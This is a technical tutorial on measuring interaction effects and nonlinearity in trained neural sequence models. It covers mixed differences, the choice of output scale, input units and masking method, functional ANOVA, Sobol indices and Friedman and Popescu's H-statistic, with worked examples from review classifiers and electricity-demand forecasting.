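# Detecting interaction effects and nonlinearity in trained neural sequence models

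## What it means for a sequence model to be additive, nonlinear or interacting

A sequence model is a trained neural network that predicts an output from an ordered series of inputs. Examples include language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and forecasting models, which take in past readings from a sensor, a market or a power grid. After training, the network is a fixed function f(x₁, …, x_d), where xᵢ is the input at position i and d is the number of positions.

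People who study a trained network often want to know whether its inputs contribute separately to its prediction. If they do, the prediction is the sum of the individual inputs' effects, so a list of those effects describes the whole function. The list is incomplete if the effect of one input depends on another.

In a network that scores film reviews as positive or negative, the word "bad" would lower the score on its own but raises it after "not", as in "the film was not bad". In a network that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from the past week's temperatures, a hot day raises the forecast. If a second hot day in a row raises it by more than the first did, the effect of today's temperature depends on yesterday's.

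### Getting one number out and taking one input away

The definitions below require f to return a single number, but a classifier returns a score for every class and a language model returns one for every possible next token. Analysts therefore pick one score. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the logit of the class being explained. A logit is a model's score before conversion to a probability. With two classes, it is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50 percent and a logit of 2 means about 88 percent. The choice of output scale matters because effects that add up on one scale may not add up on another.

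Measuring what a word contributes also requires a version of the text without it. Deleting the word would shift every later word by one position, so analysts usually mask it by substituting a mask token, neutral text or a sampled replacement. Tsang and colleagues call the neutral version a baseline, and their baseline for the phrase "not very bad" is a row of blanks.

### Additive functions, main effects and interactions

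A function is additive if it equals a sum of functions of one input each. In the notation of Mentch and Hooker (2016), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, F is additive when

F(x₁, …, x_d) = F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + … + F_d(x_d).

Each single-input function can have any shape, including curves, steps and thresholds. The part of the output that depends on one input alone is that input's main effect. An interaction is the part of the joint effect of two or more inputs that no sum of functions, each leaving out one of them, can reproduce. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) say that two variables interact when the effect of one on the response depends on the value of the other.

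Main effects can mislead when variables interact. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of coffee and Parkinson's disease. Men who drank six or more cups a week had 0.34 times the risk of men who drank none, while for women the relative risk was 1.09, with no evidence of an effect. An average over both sexes would describe neither group, and the paper calls such an average meaningless.

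Interaction is also different from correlation, which Sorokina and colleagues stress because some writers use "interaction" for both. Correlation is how the inputs vary together in the data, while interaction is about how the function combines them. The two are easy to confuse in sequences, where neighbouring inputs nearly always correlate. For example, the temperatures at two and three in the afternoon rise and fall together, but a forecasting network may simply add their effects.

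### Nonlinearity is a different property

A function is linear in an input if equal steps in that input always change the output by equal amounts, with everything else held still. Now compare two functions:

- x₁ + x₂² is nonlinear, because moving x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 3 and moving it from 2 to 3 adds 5. It is still additive. The step from 1 to 2 adds 3 whatever x₁ is.
- x₁x₂ is linear in each input taken alone, since with x₂ fixed at 5 every unit of x₁ adds 5. But the inputs interact, because with x₂ fixed at 7 every unit of x₁ adds 7.

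Berrington de González and Cox make the same distinction when discussing what to add to a poorly fitting linear model. The natural candidates are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and only the product x₁x₂ represents interaction. Realistic functions mix the two properties. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) simulate data from X₁ − √(1 − X₂) + X₃X₄ + (X₄/10)² plus random noise. X₁ has a linear main effect, X₂ has a curved one, X₃ and X₄ interact, and X₄ also adds a small curve of its own.

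In an ordinary feedforward network, interactions come from nonlinearity. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is an interaction because it cannot be written, over all values, as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* that inputs can interact in such a network only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit before the final weighted sum. Finding nonlinearity in a network therefore does not show that its inputs interact, since a network that applies a nonlinear function to each input separately and then adds the results has no interactions.

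The difference between linearity and additivity is even clearer for words. A word's effect can be called linear only after the word is represented as numbers, but we can ask whether any two words' effects add without choosing such a representation.

### The mixed difference

The simplest measurement of a pairwise interaction needs four values of f. Choose two values for each of two inputs, hold all other inputs fixed, and compute

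mixed difference = f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(neither changed).

The table works this out for the two functions above, with x₁ changing from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 1 to 2.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂² | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First changed | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Second changed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Both changed | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Mixed difference | | | 7 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 0 | 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |

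The curve in x₂² doesn't affect the result because the same rise of 3 is added once and subtracted once. In the 2020 paper, Tsang and colleagues picture the four input pairs as the corners of a rectangle and the outputs as heights above them. The mixed difference is zero exactly when a flat plane fits through all four points. For small steps, the mixed difference divided by the product of the two step lengths approximates the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. For x₁x₂, the steps are 2 and 1, and 2/(2 × 1) gives the exact derivative, 1.

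With text, "changed" can mean "visible instead of masked". In an invented example, a review classifier's logit for "positive" is 0 when both "not" and "bad" are masked, −0.5 when only "not" is visible, −2 when only "bad" is visible, and 1 when both are visible. If the two words' effects were additive, the logit with both visible would be −2.5, a probability of about 8 percent. The actual logit of 1 corresponds to about 73 percent, and the difference of 3.5 between the two logits is the mixed difference.

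A non-zero mixed difference proves that the two inputs interact. A zero is much weaker evidence that they don't, because it covers only the values tried. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a mixed difference of 0 when both inputs move from 0 to 1, where the function is linear, and of 2 when both move from −1 to 1. The result also depends on the other inputs, which Tsang and colleagues call the context. In x₁x₂x₃, for example, the first two inputs show no interaction when x₃ is 0. A thorough check of one pair would have to cover every combination of the remaining inputs. Even if each input can only be visible or masked, a twelve-word sentence has 1,024 such contexts for a single pair.

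### The formal definition, and interactions among more than two inputs

Tsang and colleagues' 2017 paper extends the idea to any number of inputs, following Sorokina and colleagues. Let I be a set of two or more inputs. It is a non-additive interaction of f if and only if it is impossible to write

f(x) = Σ f_i(x without x_i), summing over every i in I.

Each function on the right omits one member of the set but may depend on all the other inputs in any way. For two inputs, f can be written as such a sum exactly when the mixed difference is zero for all values and all contexts. If f is a function without x₁ plus a function without x₂, both cancel out of the four-term sum. Conversely, if the mixed difference is always zero, f(x₁, x₂) equals f(x₁, b₂) + f(b₁, x₂) − f(b₁, b₂) for any fixed reference values b₁ and b₂, which is a sum of the required kind.

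The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it. Tsang and colleagues give the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has an order-two interaction between x₁ and x₂ and an order-three interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. Inputs can also be linked in a chain without forming one large interaction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, use a similar function, in which x₀ interacts with x₁, and x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₄. They call the set of all four a spurious interaction, because one part of the function omits x₀ and the other omits x₂ and x₄.

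Under this definition, an interaction of order three requires every pair of its inputs to interact. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 do not interact. Then f is the sum of a function that does not depend on x₁ and a function that does not depend on x₂. We can add a third function that is zero everywhere, and so does not depend on x₃, without changing f. The sum then meets the condition for no interaction among {1, 2, 3}. The same argument applies to larger sets, so an interaction of order d implies an interaction in every subset of two or more of its inputs. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit the observation to a 2004 paper by the statistician Giles Hooker, use it to save work by testing a triple only after finding that all three of its pairs interact.

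The converse is false. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, every pair interacts, but each term leaves out one of the inputs, so there is no interaction of order three. Averaging can also hide the pairwise interactions that the rule guarantees. If each input of x₁x₂x₃ takes the values −1 and 1, the mixed difference of the first two is 4 when x₃ is 1 and −4 when x₃ is −1, so its mean over the two contexts is zero even though the pair interacts in both.

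### Three questions about a detected interaction

Whether inputs interact can be a question about a particular trained network, the training procedure, or the process that generated the data. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben et al., 2023) distinguishes these levels for two other summaries of a model, and the same distinction applies to interactions.

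- Does the frozen network interact? Running that network on altered inputs answers this, and one non-zero mixed difference, beyond rounding error, is enough for a yes.
- Does a network trained this way usually interact? The evidence is a set of networks trained anew, on fresh or resampled data and from different random starts, in which the interaction either recurs or does not.
- Does the process that produced the data interact? Here the evidence has to come from data that played no part in training, for instance whether a model free to use the interaction predicts them better than an equally good model that cannot.

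Molnar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a researcher who fits a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to 918 heart disease records. A plot of predicted risk against age shows a small bump around 55. The bump is certainly in the model, but a forest trained on another sample of patients might lack it, and the true risk may have no such bump. Golchian and Wright account for this variation by averaging an explanation over repeated fits, 15 in much of their study, and estimating its uncertainty from how much it varies between fits. An uncertainty estimate based on a single fixed model is too small for a claim about the data.

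The interactions in a model may not match those among the real variables. Sorokina and colleagues warn that a model may contain spurious interactions in regions where training data were scarce, because the data there did not constrain its shape. A model built as a sum of single-input functions will show no interaction, however strongly the real variables interact. When two inputs carry almost the same information, as adjacent readings in a time series often do, a model can use either, and an interaction that belongs to one of them may appear weakly on both.

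Sometimes an interaction in a model is of interest mainly as evidence about the process that generated the data. For example, Sorokina and colleagues found a strong interaction between time and location in records of bird abundance. They attribute this to a fatal eye disease that was spreading slowly from the northeastern United States.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

The mixed difference for a frozen network and a given input is a calculation with no sampling error. Generalising introduces sampling error, whether from 200 sentences to all sentences, from ten training runs to the training method, or from a dataset to the process that generated it. A mixed difference might then look large only because of the sample.

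To test for interactions, statisticians take additivity, the absence of interactions, as the null hypothesis and measure how poorly the data fit it. Mentch and Hooker distinguish two versions of this hypothesis. Total additivity means that no variables interact. Partial additivity means that a chosen pair, x₁ and x₂, do not interact with each other, though either may interact with x₃. Rejecting partial additivity establishes that x₁ and x₂ interact, but not whether any other pair does.

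A p-value expresses the misfit as a probability. The American Statistical Association informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). Suppose the average mixed difference over 200 sentences is 0.4 logits. The p-value is 0.03 if, under the null hypothesis and the model's other assumptions, 3% of samples of this size would give an average at least that far from zero.

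That 3 percent figure is calculated by assuming that additivity holds, so it is not the probability that additivity is true. The "specified model" also includes every other assumption behind the calculation, such as independent observations or a series whose behaviour does not change over time. A small p-value may therefore be evidence against one of those assumptions rather than against additivity. A large p-value does not show that the inputs are additive, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. The American Statistical Association's later *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values as important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

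The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough sentences, an average mixed difference of 0.01 logits can produce a p-value far below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though a shift that small would change a probability of 50 percent by only 0.25 percentage points.

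## Choosing the output scale, the input units and the replacement for removed text

A mixed difference depends on which number the analyst uses as the output, what counts as one input, and what replaces a removed input. Each of these choices can create or hide an interaction, even though the network stays the same.

Together, the three decisions define a value function, f(S), the chosen output when the inputs in the set S stay visible and the rest are replaced. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses this convention. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025), which also presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs, lets S stand for the masked inputs instead. Swapping the conventions does not change the mixed difference of a pair, but it reverses the sign of the equivalent calculation for three inputs.

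### Output scale

Suppose a classifier's logit for "positive" is 0 when "clever" and "funny" are both masked, and each word adds 2 when unmasked. The table shows the same four runs, one for each combination of masked words, on three scales.

| Visible words | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| "clever" | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| "funny" | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
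| Both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

The first word raises the probability by 0.381 and the second by only 0.101, because a probability cannot exceed 1. An analyst will find an interaction in the probabilities but not in the logits.

Conversely, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mixed difference of 0, but the corresponding logits have one of about 0.50. The sign can also depend on the scale. If the two words together brought the logit to 4.5 instead of 4, the mixed difference would be 0.5 in logits and −0.27 in probabilities.

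Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In the earlier example, "bad" lowers the logit when "not" is masked and raises it when "not" is visible. An additive function cannot produce this reversal, so a reversal is stronger evidence of interaction than a mixed difference that appears on only one scale.

Logits are a suitable scale for testing whether the network adds up evidence from its inputs. A classifier's last layer usually computes them as weighted sums before they are converted to probabilities, so they exclude any interaction that only the conversion creates. With several classes, though, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can change without affecting the prediction. The difference between two logits, such as "yes" minus "no", isn't affected by such a shift and equals the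 logarithm of the odds between the two answers.

Probabilities are better for questions about behaviour, such as how much more often a model would choose an answer if it saw both words.

For generated text, analysts often fix the model's original answer and measure its log-probability under each masking. For question answering, Kang and colleagues average this log-probability over tokens and call the result negative log-perplexity. For film reviews, they use the logit of the positive class instead. Butler and colleagues name perplexity itself, the exponential of the negative average, as their value function for question answering. Effects that add up in average log-probability generally don't add up in perplexity, and vice versa. Both scales measure support for the original answer, not what the model would write instead.

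A loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, so it suits testing whether inputs jointly improve accuracy. However, the loss can show an interaction even when the forecaster is additive. Suppose the true demand is 10, and the forecaster predicts 4 with neither of two readings, 7 with either one alone and 10 with both. The mixed difference of the forecasts is 0, but the squared errors are 36, 9, 9 and 0, and their mixed difference is 18.

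### Input units

An analyst can divide a text into tokens, words, sentences or documents, and a time series into single steps or longer windows. Any interaction inside a unit becomes part of that unit's main effect. In the earlier example, "not" and "bad" had a mixed difference of 3.5 logits. If the analyst treats "not bad" as one unit, only two of the four runs remain, one with the phrase masked (logit 0) and one with it visible (logit 1). The phrase then has a main effect of 1, and the analyst can no longer measure the interaction between its words.

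The same thing happens in x₁x₂ + x₃. If x₁ and x₂ form a single unit u, the function is additive in u and x₃. The same grouping turns the third-order interaction in x₁x₂x₃ into a second-order one.

If no member of one group interacts with any member of another, the two groups do not interact either. This is because the mixed difference between the groups is a sum of mixed differences between their members, with the inputs changed one at a time. But these terms can cancel, so grouping can hide an interaction. For example, if every input in x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ changes from 0 to 1, the first product contributes 1 to the mixed difference and the second contributes −1, so the group of x₁ and x₂ appears not to interact with x₃.

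Sometimes an analyst wants to ignore interactions inside a unit. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, study classifiers that take an image and a text. They compare each classifier's predictions with those of the closest function of the form f_T(text) + f_V(image). Two words in a caption may interact strongly without affecting this comparison, because the whole caption is one unit. Hessel and Lee suggest the same approach for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

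Tokens are the units a language model receives, but their boundaries can fall inside words. If a model splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", masking the first token leaves a word with the opposite meaning. The resulting interaction is real, but it is between parts of a single word. Words are therefore a better unit for studying negation or emphasis, and sentences for studying how a model combines facts. Kang and colleagues use words for film reviews and sentences for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles.

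Larger units also require fewer model runs, since n units have 2ⁿ possible maskings, over a million for twenty units. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses ten randomly chosen words per sentence, excluding punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"). Many stop-word lists include "not". If "not" is excluded and stays visible in every run, its interaction with "bad" becomes part of the main effect of "bad". In the earlier example, "bad" would then appear to raise the logit by 1.5.

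In a time series, a week of hourly readings has 168 steps and 14,028 pairs, while daily windows give seven units and 21 pairs. Masking one hour may have little effect because the neighbouring hours carry almost the same information. The measured interactions also depend on where the windows start and end. Windows that run from Monday to Sunday hide an interaction between a hot Saturday and a hot Sunday, because both days fall in the same unit, but not one between Sunday and Monday. Analysts can check for this dependence by shifting the boundaries and measuring again.

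### Replacing a removed input

For numerical inputs, the replacement is a baseline value, and the size of an interaction can depend heavily on it. For x₁x₂, the mixed difference between the actual values and the baselines b₁ and b₂ is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). If the actual values are 3 and 2, the difference is 2 with baselines of 1 and 1, and 6 with baselines of 0 and 0. If b₁ is 3, the difference is 0 for any b₂. Zero is not necessarily a neutral baseline, since a temperature of 0 °C represents a cold day.

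For text, a mask token keeps every other word in its position, but the result may be unlike anything in the training data. BERT-family models learn to fill in masked tokens, usually with about 15 percent of the tokens selected at a time. Butler and colleagues apply such a model to film reviews and draw maskings uniformly at random, which hides about half of the words on average. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no mask token, so they process a written-out mask marker as strange text.

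Training constrains a network's outputs mainly on inputs that resemble the training data, so the network may respond oddly to masks. Three of the four runs in a mixed difference use altered text, so an odd response to the masks can look like an interaction between words. Suppose a network ignores two words completely, but its logit falls by 1 if the text contains any mask token. The logit is 0 with both words visible and −1 in the other three runs. The mixed difference is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, although neither word has any effect.

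Deleting words avoids introducing foreign symbols, but it moves the later words and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Substituting neutral text, such as "rather" for "not", keeps the length and often the grammar, but the new words have their own effects. Replacing words with synonyms instead tests whether a detected interaction depends on the exact wording.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measured how much the removal method matters. They used LLaMA 3.2-3B to compute how much premises raise the log-probability of a claim, for 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They removed premises either by deleting them or by applying an attention mask, which leaves a premise in the sequence but prevents the claim's tokens from drawing on it directly. The table gives the average gains over having no premises, in bits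 (base-2 logarithms) per token, and the resulting mixed differences.

| Visible premises | Deletion | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.836 | 6.680 |
| Second only | 0.819 | 6.506 |
| Both | 1.343 | 6.741 |
| Mixed difference | −0.312 | −6.445 |

Both mixed differences are negative, so the premises overlap in what they contribute, but the second difference is about twenty times as large as the first. Goodall and colleagues explain that the hidden premises still occupy positions in the sequence, which inflates all three gains by a similar amount. Even the gain from both premises is inflated, although neither is hidden in that run, so most of the inflation must come from the comparison run, in which both are hidden.

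Their own measure, synergy, subtracts only the larger single gain from the joint gain, so most of the inflation cancels. Even so, the average synergy changes from 0.32 with deletion to −0.09 with the attention mask, and the sign differs between the two methods for 59 percent of the claims. The mixed difference subtracts both single gains from the joint gain. All three gains are inflated, so one full share of the inflation remains in the result.

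Goodall and colleagues prefer deletion for independent passages such as these premises. In a conversation, where later messages respond to earlier ones, they use an attention mask and compare sequences of the same length, because deleting a message would change the positions and internal representations of everything after it.

Another option is to resample the replacement from real data. Hessel and Lee run their classifier on every combination of text and image in a dataset, which takes N² runs for N examples. The texts and images are all real, but many of the pairs are mismatched.

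### Correlated inputs

An analyst who uses resampling must decide whether a replacement should fit the inputs that remain. Suppose two sensors always give identical readings with a mean of 0, both now read 2, and the network adds them. If the analyst draws replacements independently of the visible sensor, the average outputs are 4 with both visible, 2 with either one and 0 with neither. The mixed difference is 0, as it should be for an additive function, but most of these runs contain pairs of readings that never occur together.

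If the replacement has to be consistent with the visible sensor, a reading of 2 there implies a replacement of 2. The average output is then 4 with both sensors visible, 4 with either one and 0 with neither, so the mixed difference is −4. All these inputs are realistic, but the interaction comes entirely from the dependence between the sensors. Hessel and Lee draw replacements independently and cite earlier arguments by the statisticians Giles Hooker and Jerome Friedman for doing so.

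Independent replacement can create unrealistic combinations of inputs, and correlated data may not determine how a network behaves on them. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures at two and three in the afternoon. The function x₁x₂ has an interaction, while (x₁² + x₂²)/2 is additive. At 20 and 21 degrees they give 420 and 420.5, so they are hard to distinguish using data in which neighbouring temperatures are always close. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, however, their mixed differences at these temperatures are 420 and 0, because the calculation also uses the functions' outputs at combinations such as 20 degrees at two o'clock and 0 degrees at three.

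Hooker argued in 2007 that the usual diagnostics can put too much weight on a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability, where a machine-learning model may extrapolate badly. To address this, he weighted the analysis by how likely each combination of inputs is.

### Hooker's weighted decomposition

The starting point is functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a constant, main effects and interactions of increasing order:

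f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

This equation alone does not fix the components, because part of a main effect could be moved into an interaction. For independent inputs, the standard solution, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, set it out, gives the following pairwise component:

f₁₂ = E[f | x₁, x₂] − E[f | x₁] − E[f | x₂] + E[f].

Here E[f | x₁] is the average output over inputs that share the given value of x₁. The formula is a mixed difference that uses averages instead of single runs. It does not isolate interactions when inputs are dependent, and it gives a misleading value of −4 for the two identical sensors.

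Hooker instead chooses all the components together to minimise

∫ (f(x) − Σ g_S(x_S))² w(x) dx,

where the sum covers every set of inputs S, and w(x) is the probability density of the inputs. The components must also satisfy

∫ f_S(x_S) g_T(x_T) w(x) dx = 0

for every function g_T of a smaller set T contained in S. For a pair, this means that the interaction component must average to zero at each fixed value of x₁ and at each fixed value of x₂. The averages are over the data distribution, so the pairwise component contains nothing that a main effect could explain on realistic inputs.

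*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) proves a closely related result. If we fit f as closely as possible, under the weighting w, with a sum of functions that each leave out one input, the remainder is uncorrelated with every function that leaves out an input. If it were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that function would improve the fit, so the fit would not have been the best possible. The remainder is therefore the part of f that requires all the inputs together.

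The weights can change the measured size of an interaction even when the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose two words have a mixed difference of 4. If all four combinations of visible and absent words are equally common, the best additive fit misses each output by 1. Now suppose the outputs are the same, but both words are present in 49 percent of texts, both are absent in another 49 percent, and each appears alone in 1 percent. The best weighted fit then misses the two common outputs by 0.04 and the two rare ones by 1.96. The root-mean-square size of the interaction falls from 1 to 0.28.

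The size of the interaction therefore depends on the density as well as on the network. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) defines the components relative to a chosen density w. The unweighted mixed difference is more useful if future inputs may contain one word without the other, while the weighted component describes how much their interaction matters on data like those already observed.

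Ferrere and colleagues restate a theorem that the weighted decomposition is unique if the input density has a positive lower bound over the whole range of inputs, which requires every combination of inputs to be possible. The identical sensors violate this condition because their readings always match. No weighting can determine from those readings alone whether the network should use x₁x₂ or x₁².

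The other, practical limitation is that the analyst must estimate the joint density, which is difficult with many inputs (*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, 2016). A week of hourly readings already has 168 dimensions. Treating the inputs as independent would simplify the estimate but bring back the unrealistic combinations.

Making only small changes to an input also keeps it near the data, and takes less computation. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) moves one input across a narrow interval containing its observed value, keeps the other inputs at their recorded values, and examines how the change in the prediction depends on those other inputs. Heiß and colleagues report that the method still has limitations when inputs are strongly correlated.

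### Options for each choice

| Choice | Option | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Logit or logit difference | Closest to how the network adds evidence | Does not directly give the change in behaviour |
| | Probability | Shows how often an answer would change | Limits at 0 and 1 can create interactions |
| | Log-probability of a fixed answer | Works for generated text | Ignores alternative answers |
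| | Loss | Measures the effect on accuracy | Needs the correct answer; can add interactions |
| Units | Tokens or time steps | Match the network's input | Many pairs; tokens may split words |
| | Words | Suit negation and emphasis | Many combinations in long texts |
| | Sentences or windows | Fewer runs | Hide interactions inside a unit |
| Replacement | Mask token | Keeps positions | May be unfamiliar to the model |
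| | Deletion | Suits independent passages | Shifts later text |
| | Neutral text | Can keep length and grammar | Has effects of its own |
| | Resampling from data | Uses real values or passages | Needs many runs; may create unrealistic combinations |

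## Measuring interaction between inputs chosen in advance

An analyst often has reason to suspect that two particular inputs interact, such as "not" and the adjective after it, or two hot days in a row. A mixed difference tests the pair at two values of each input. To cover more values, the analyst can run the network on every combination in a grid and compare the outputs with the closest additive table.

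### Factorial grids

Suppose a network forecasts electricity demand from yesterday's temperature, today's temperature, and other inputs that we hold fixed. Testing every combination of two values for yesterday and three for today takes six runs.

| | Today mild | Today warm | Today hot | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday mild | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Yesterday hot | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Column mean | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |

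The additive table that fits best, in the sense of least squares, has a simple formula:

fitted value = row mean + column mean − grand mean.

We subtract the grand mean because the row mean and the column mean both include it. In the top left cell, the fitted value is 2 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0. The network's output there is 1, which leaves a residual of 1. The residuals for the whole grid are (1, 0.5, −1.5) in the first row and (−1, −0.5, 1.5) in the second. If the network were additive over these values, all six residuals would be zero.

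The squared residuals add up to 7. The squared distances of the six outputs from the grand mean add up to 41.5, so the interaction accounts for 7/41.5, or 17 percent, of the variation in the grid. The rows account for 13.5 (33 percent) and the columns for 21 (51 percent).

A single residual doesn't show where the interaction is, because the fit spreads any misfit over the whole table. Mixed differences between neighbouring columns show this better. They are 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 from mild to warm and 9 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 4 from warm to hot, so most of the interaction comes from the hottest days. Without the last column, the interaction share would fall from 17 to 5 percent. The share therefore depends on the chosen values as much as on the network, so an analyst should choose values that will occur when the network is used.

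In a two-by-two grid, every residual is a quarter of the mixed difference, with a plus or minus sign.

The interaction between the chosen inputs can also depend on the other inputs, and averaging over these contexts can cancel interactions of opposite sign. It is therefore safer to compute the residuals in each context and then average their squares. An average over a sample of contexts can also leave a residual by chance, so the tests in a later section are needed.

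### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

The grid calculation is a small case of functional ANOVA, with two inputs and six equally likely combinations. The row and column effects are the main effects and the residuals are the pairwise component. The formula that the previous section gave for pairs extends to any set S of independent inputs:

f_S(x_S) = E[f | x_S] − Σ f_T(x_T), summing over every smaller set T inside S, including the empty set.

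When the inputs are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Dividing by that variance gives the Sobol index of each set:

S_S = Var(f_S) / Var(f).

For a pair of inputs, this is the share of variance that *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) attributes to their interaction, beyond their individual contributions. In the grid above, this share is 17 percent.

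The tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) also covers the first-order index S_i, which measures the main effect of input i, and the total index T_i, which adds up the indices of all sets of inputs that contain i. The difference T_i − S_i is therefore the share of variance due to interactions of any order that involve input i.

For example, let three independent inputs take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and let

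f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The four terms have variances of 4, 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 10.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Share from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third input has no main effect and no pairwise interactions, but it changes the output through the third-order term. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every input in it.

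Estimating a total index does not require the analyst to find the separate components. One can draw an input x at random, make a copy x′ in which only the i-th value is drawn again, and average over many such pairs:

T_i = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f)).

This takes two runs per pair, however many inputs the network has, but the result does not show which inputs interact with input i.

If the inputs are correlated, the components can be correlated too, and their variances no longer add up to the total variance. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that generalisations for dependent inputs exist. Hooker's weighted decomposition, described in the previous section, is one way to define the components in that case.

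The output can also be a vector. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) decomposes the internal representation vectors of language models over three factors A, B and C. Each component is also a vector, and the three-way component is what remains after subtracting the mean, the three main effects and the three pairwise components.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) introduced a measure of interaction that many analysts use on models of tabular data. It starts from partial dependence, the average output when one or two inputs take chosen values and the others take values from the data. For a pair of inputs, the analyst sets x_j and x_k to their values in one record, runs the model with the remaining inputs from each of the N records, and averages the outputs. Repeating this for every record takes N² runs.

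Write PD_j, PD_k and PD_jk for the partial dependence on x_j, on x_k and on both, each shifted to have a mean of zero. The statistic, as *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) writes it out, is the square root of

H²_jk = Σ [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / Σ PD_jk²,

where both sums run over the records. The numerator measures how far the joint effect is from the sum of the separate effects, and the denominator measures the joint effect itself. For the six outputs in the demand grid, H² is 7/41.5 and H is 0.41.

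With independent inputs, H² is the pair's Sobol index divided by its closed index. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) defines the closed index as the share of variance from all subsets of the pair. In the three-input example, the first two inputs as a pair have a Sobol index of 0.4 and a closed index of 0.9, so H is √(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.67.

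H can be large even when a pair of inputs has almost no effect, because it is a ratio. Suppose the output is 4 logits when two words are both visible and 0 when either or both are hidden. Then H² is 1/3 and H is 0.58. If the output with both words visible is 0.001 logits instead, H is still 0.58, although the effect is negligible. For irrelevant inputs, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero, so small errors in the fitted model determine their ratio.

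*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated data in which only x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ to x₁₀ have no effect. In a random forest trained on these data, H identified the real interaction but also showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant variables. Nearly all of these disappeared when the analysis used only the numerator, which is in the units of the output and so stays small when the effect is small. With correlated variables, however, a moderate false interaction between x₄ and x₅ remained.

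The denominator also makes pairs hard to compare. *REPID* (2022) shows that the main effects cancel in the numerator but stay in the denominator. With inputs of −1 and 1, x₁x₂ has an H of 1 and 3x₁ + x₁x₂ has an H of 0.32, although the interaction is the same in both. Friedman and Popescu recommend testing only variables that matter to the model overall. This avoids the worst ratios, but H still depends on the main effects.

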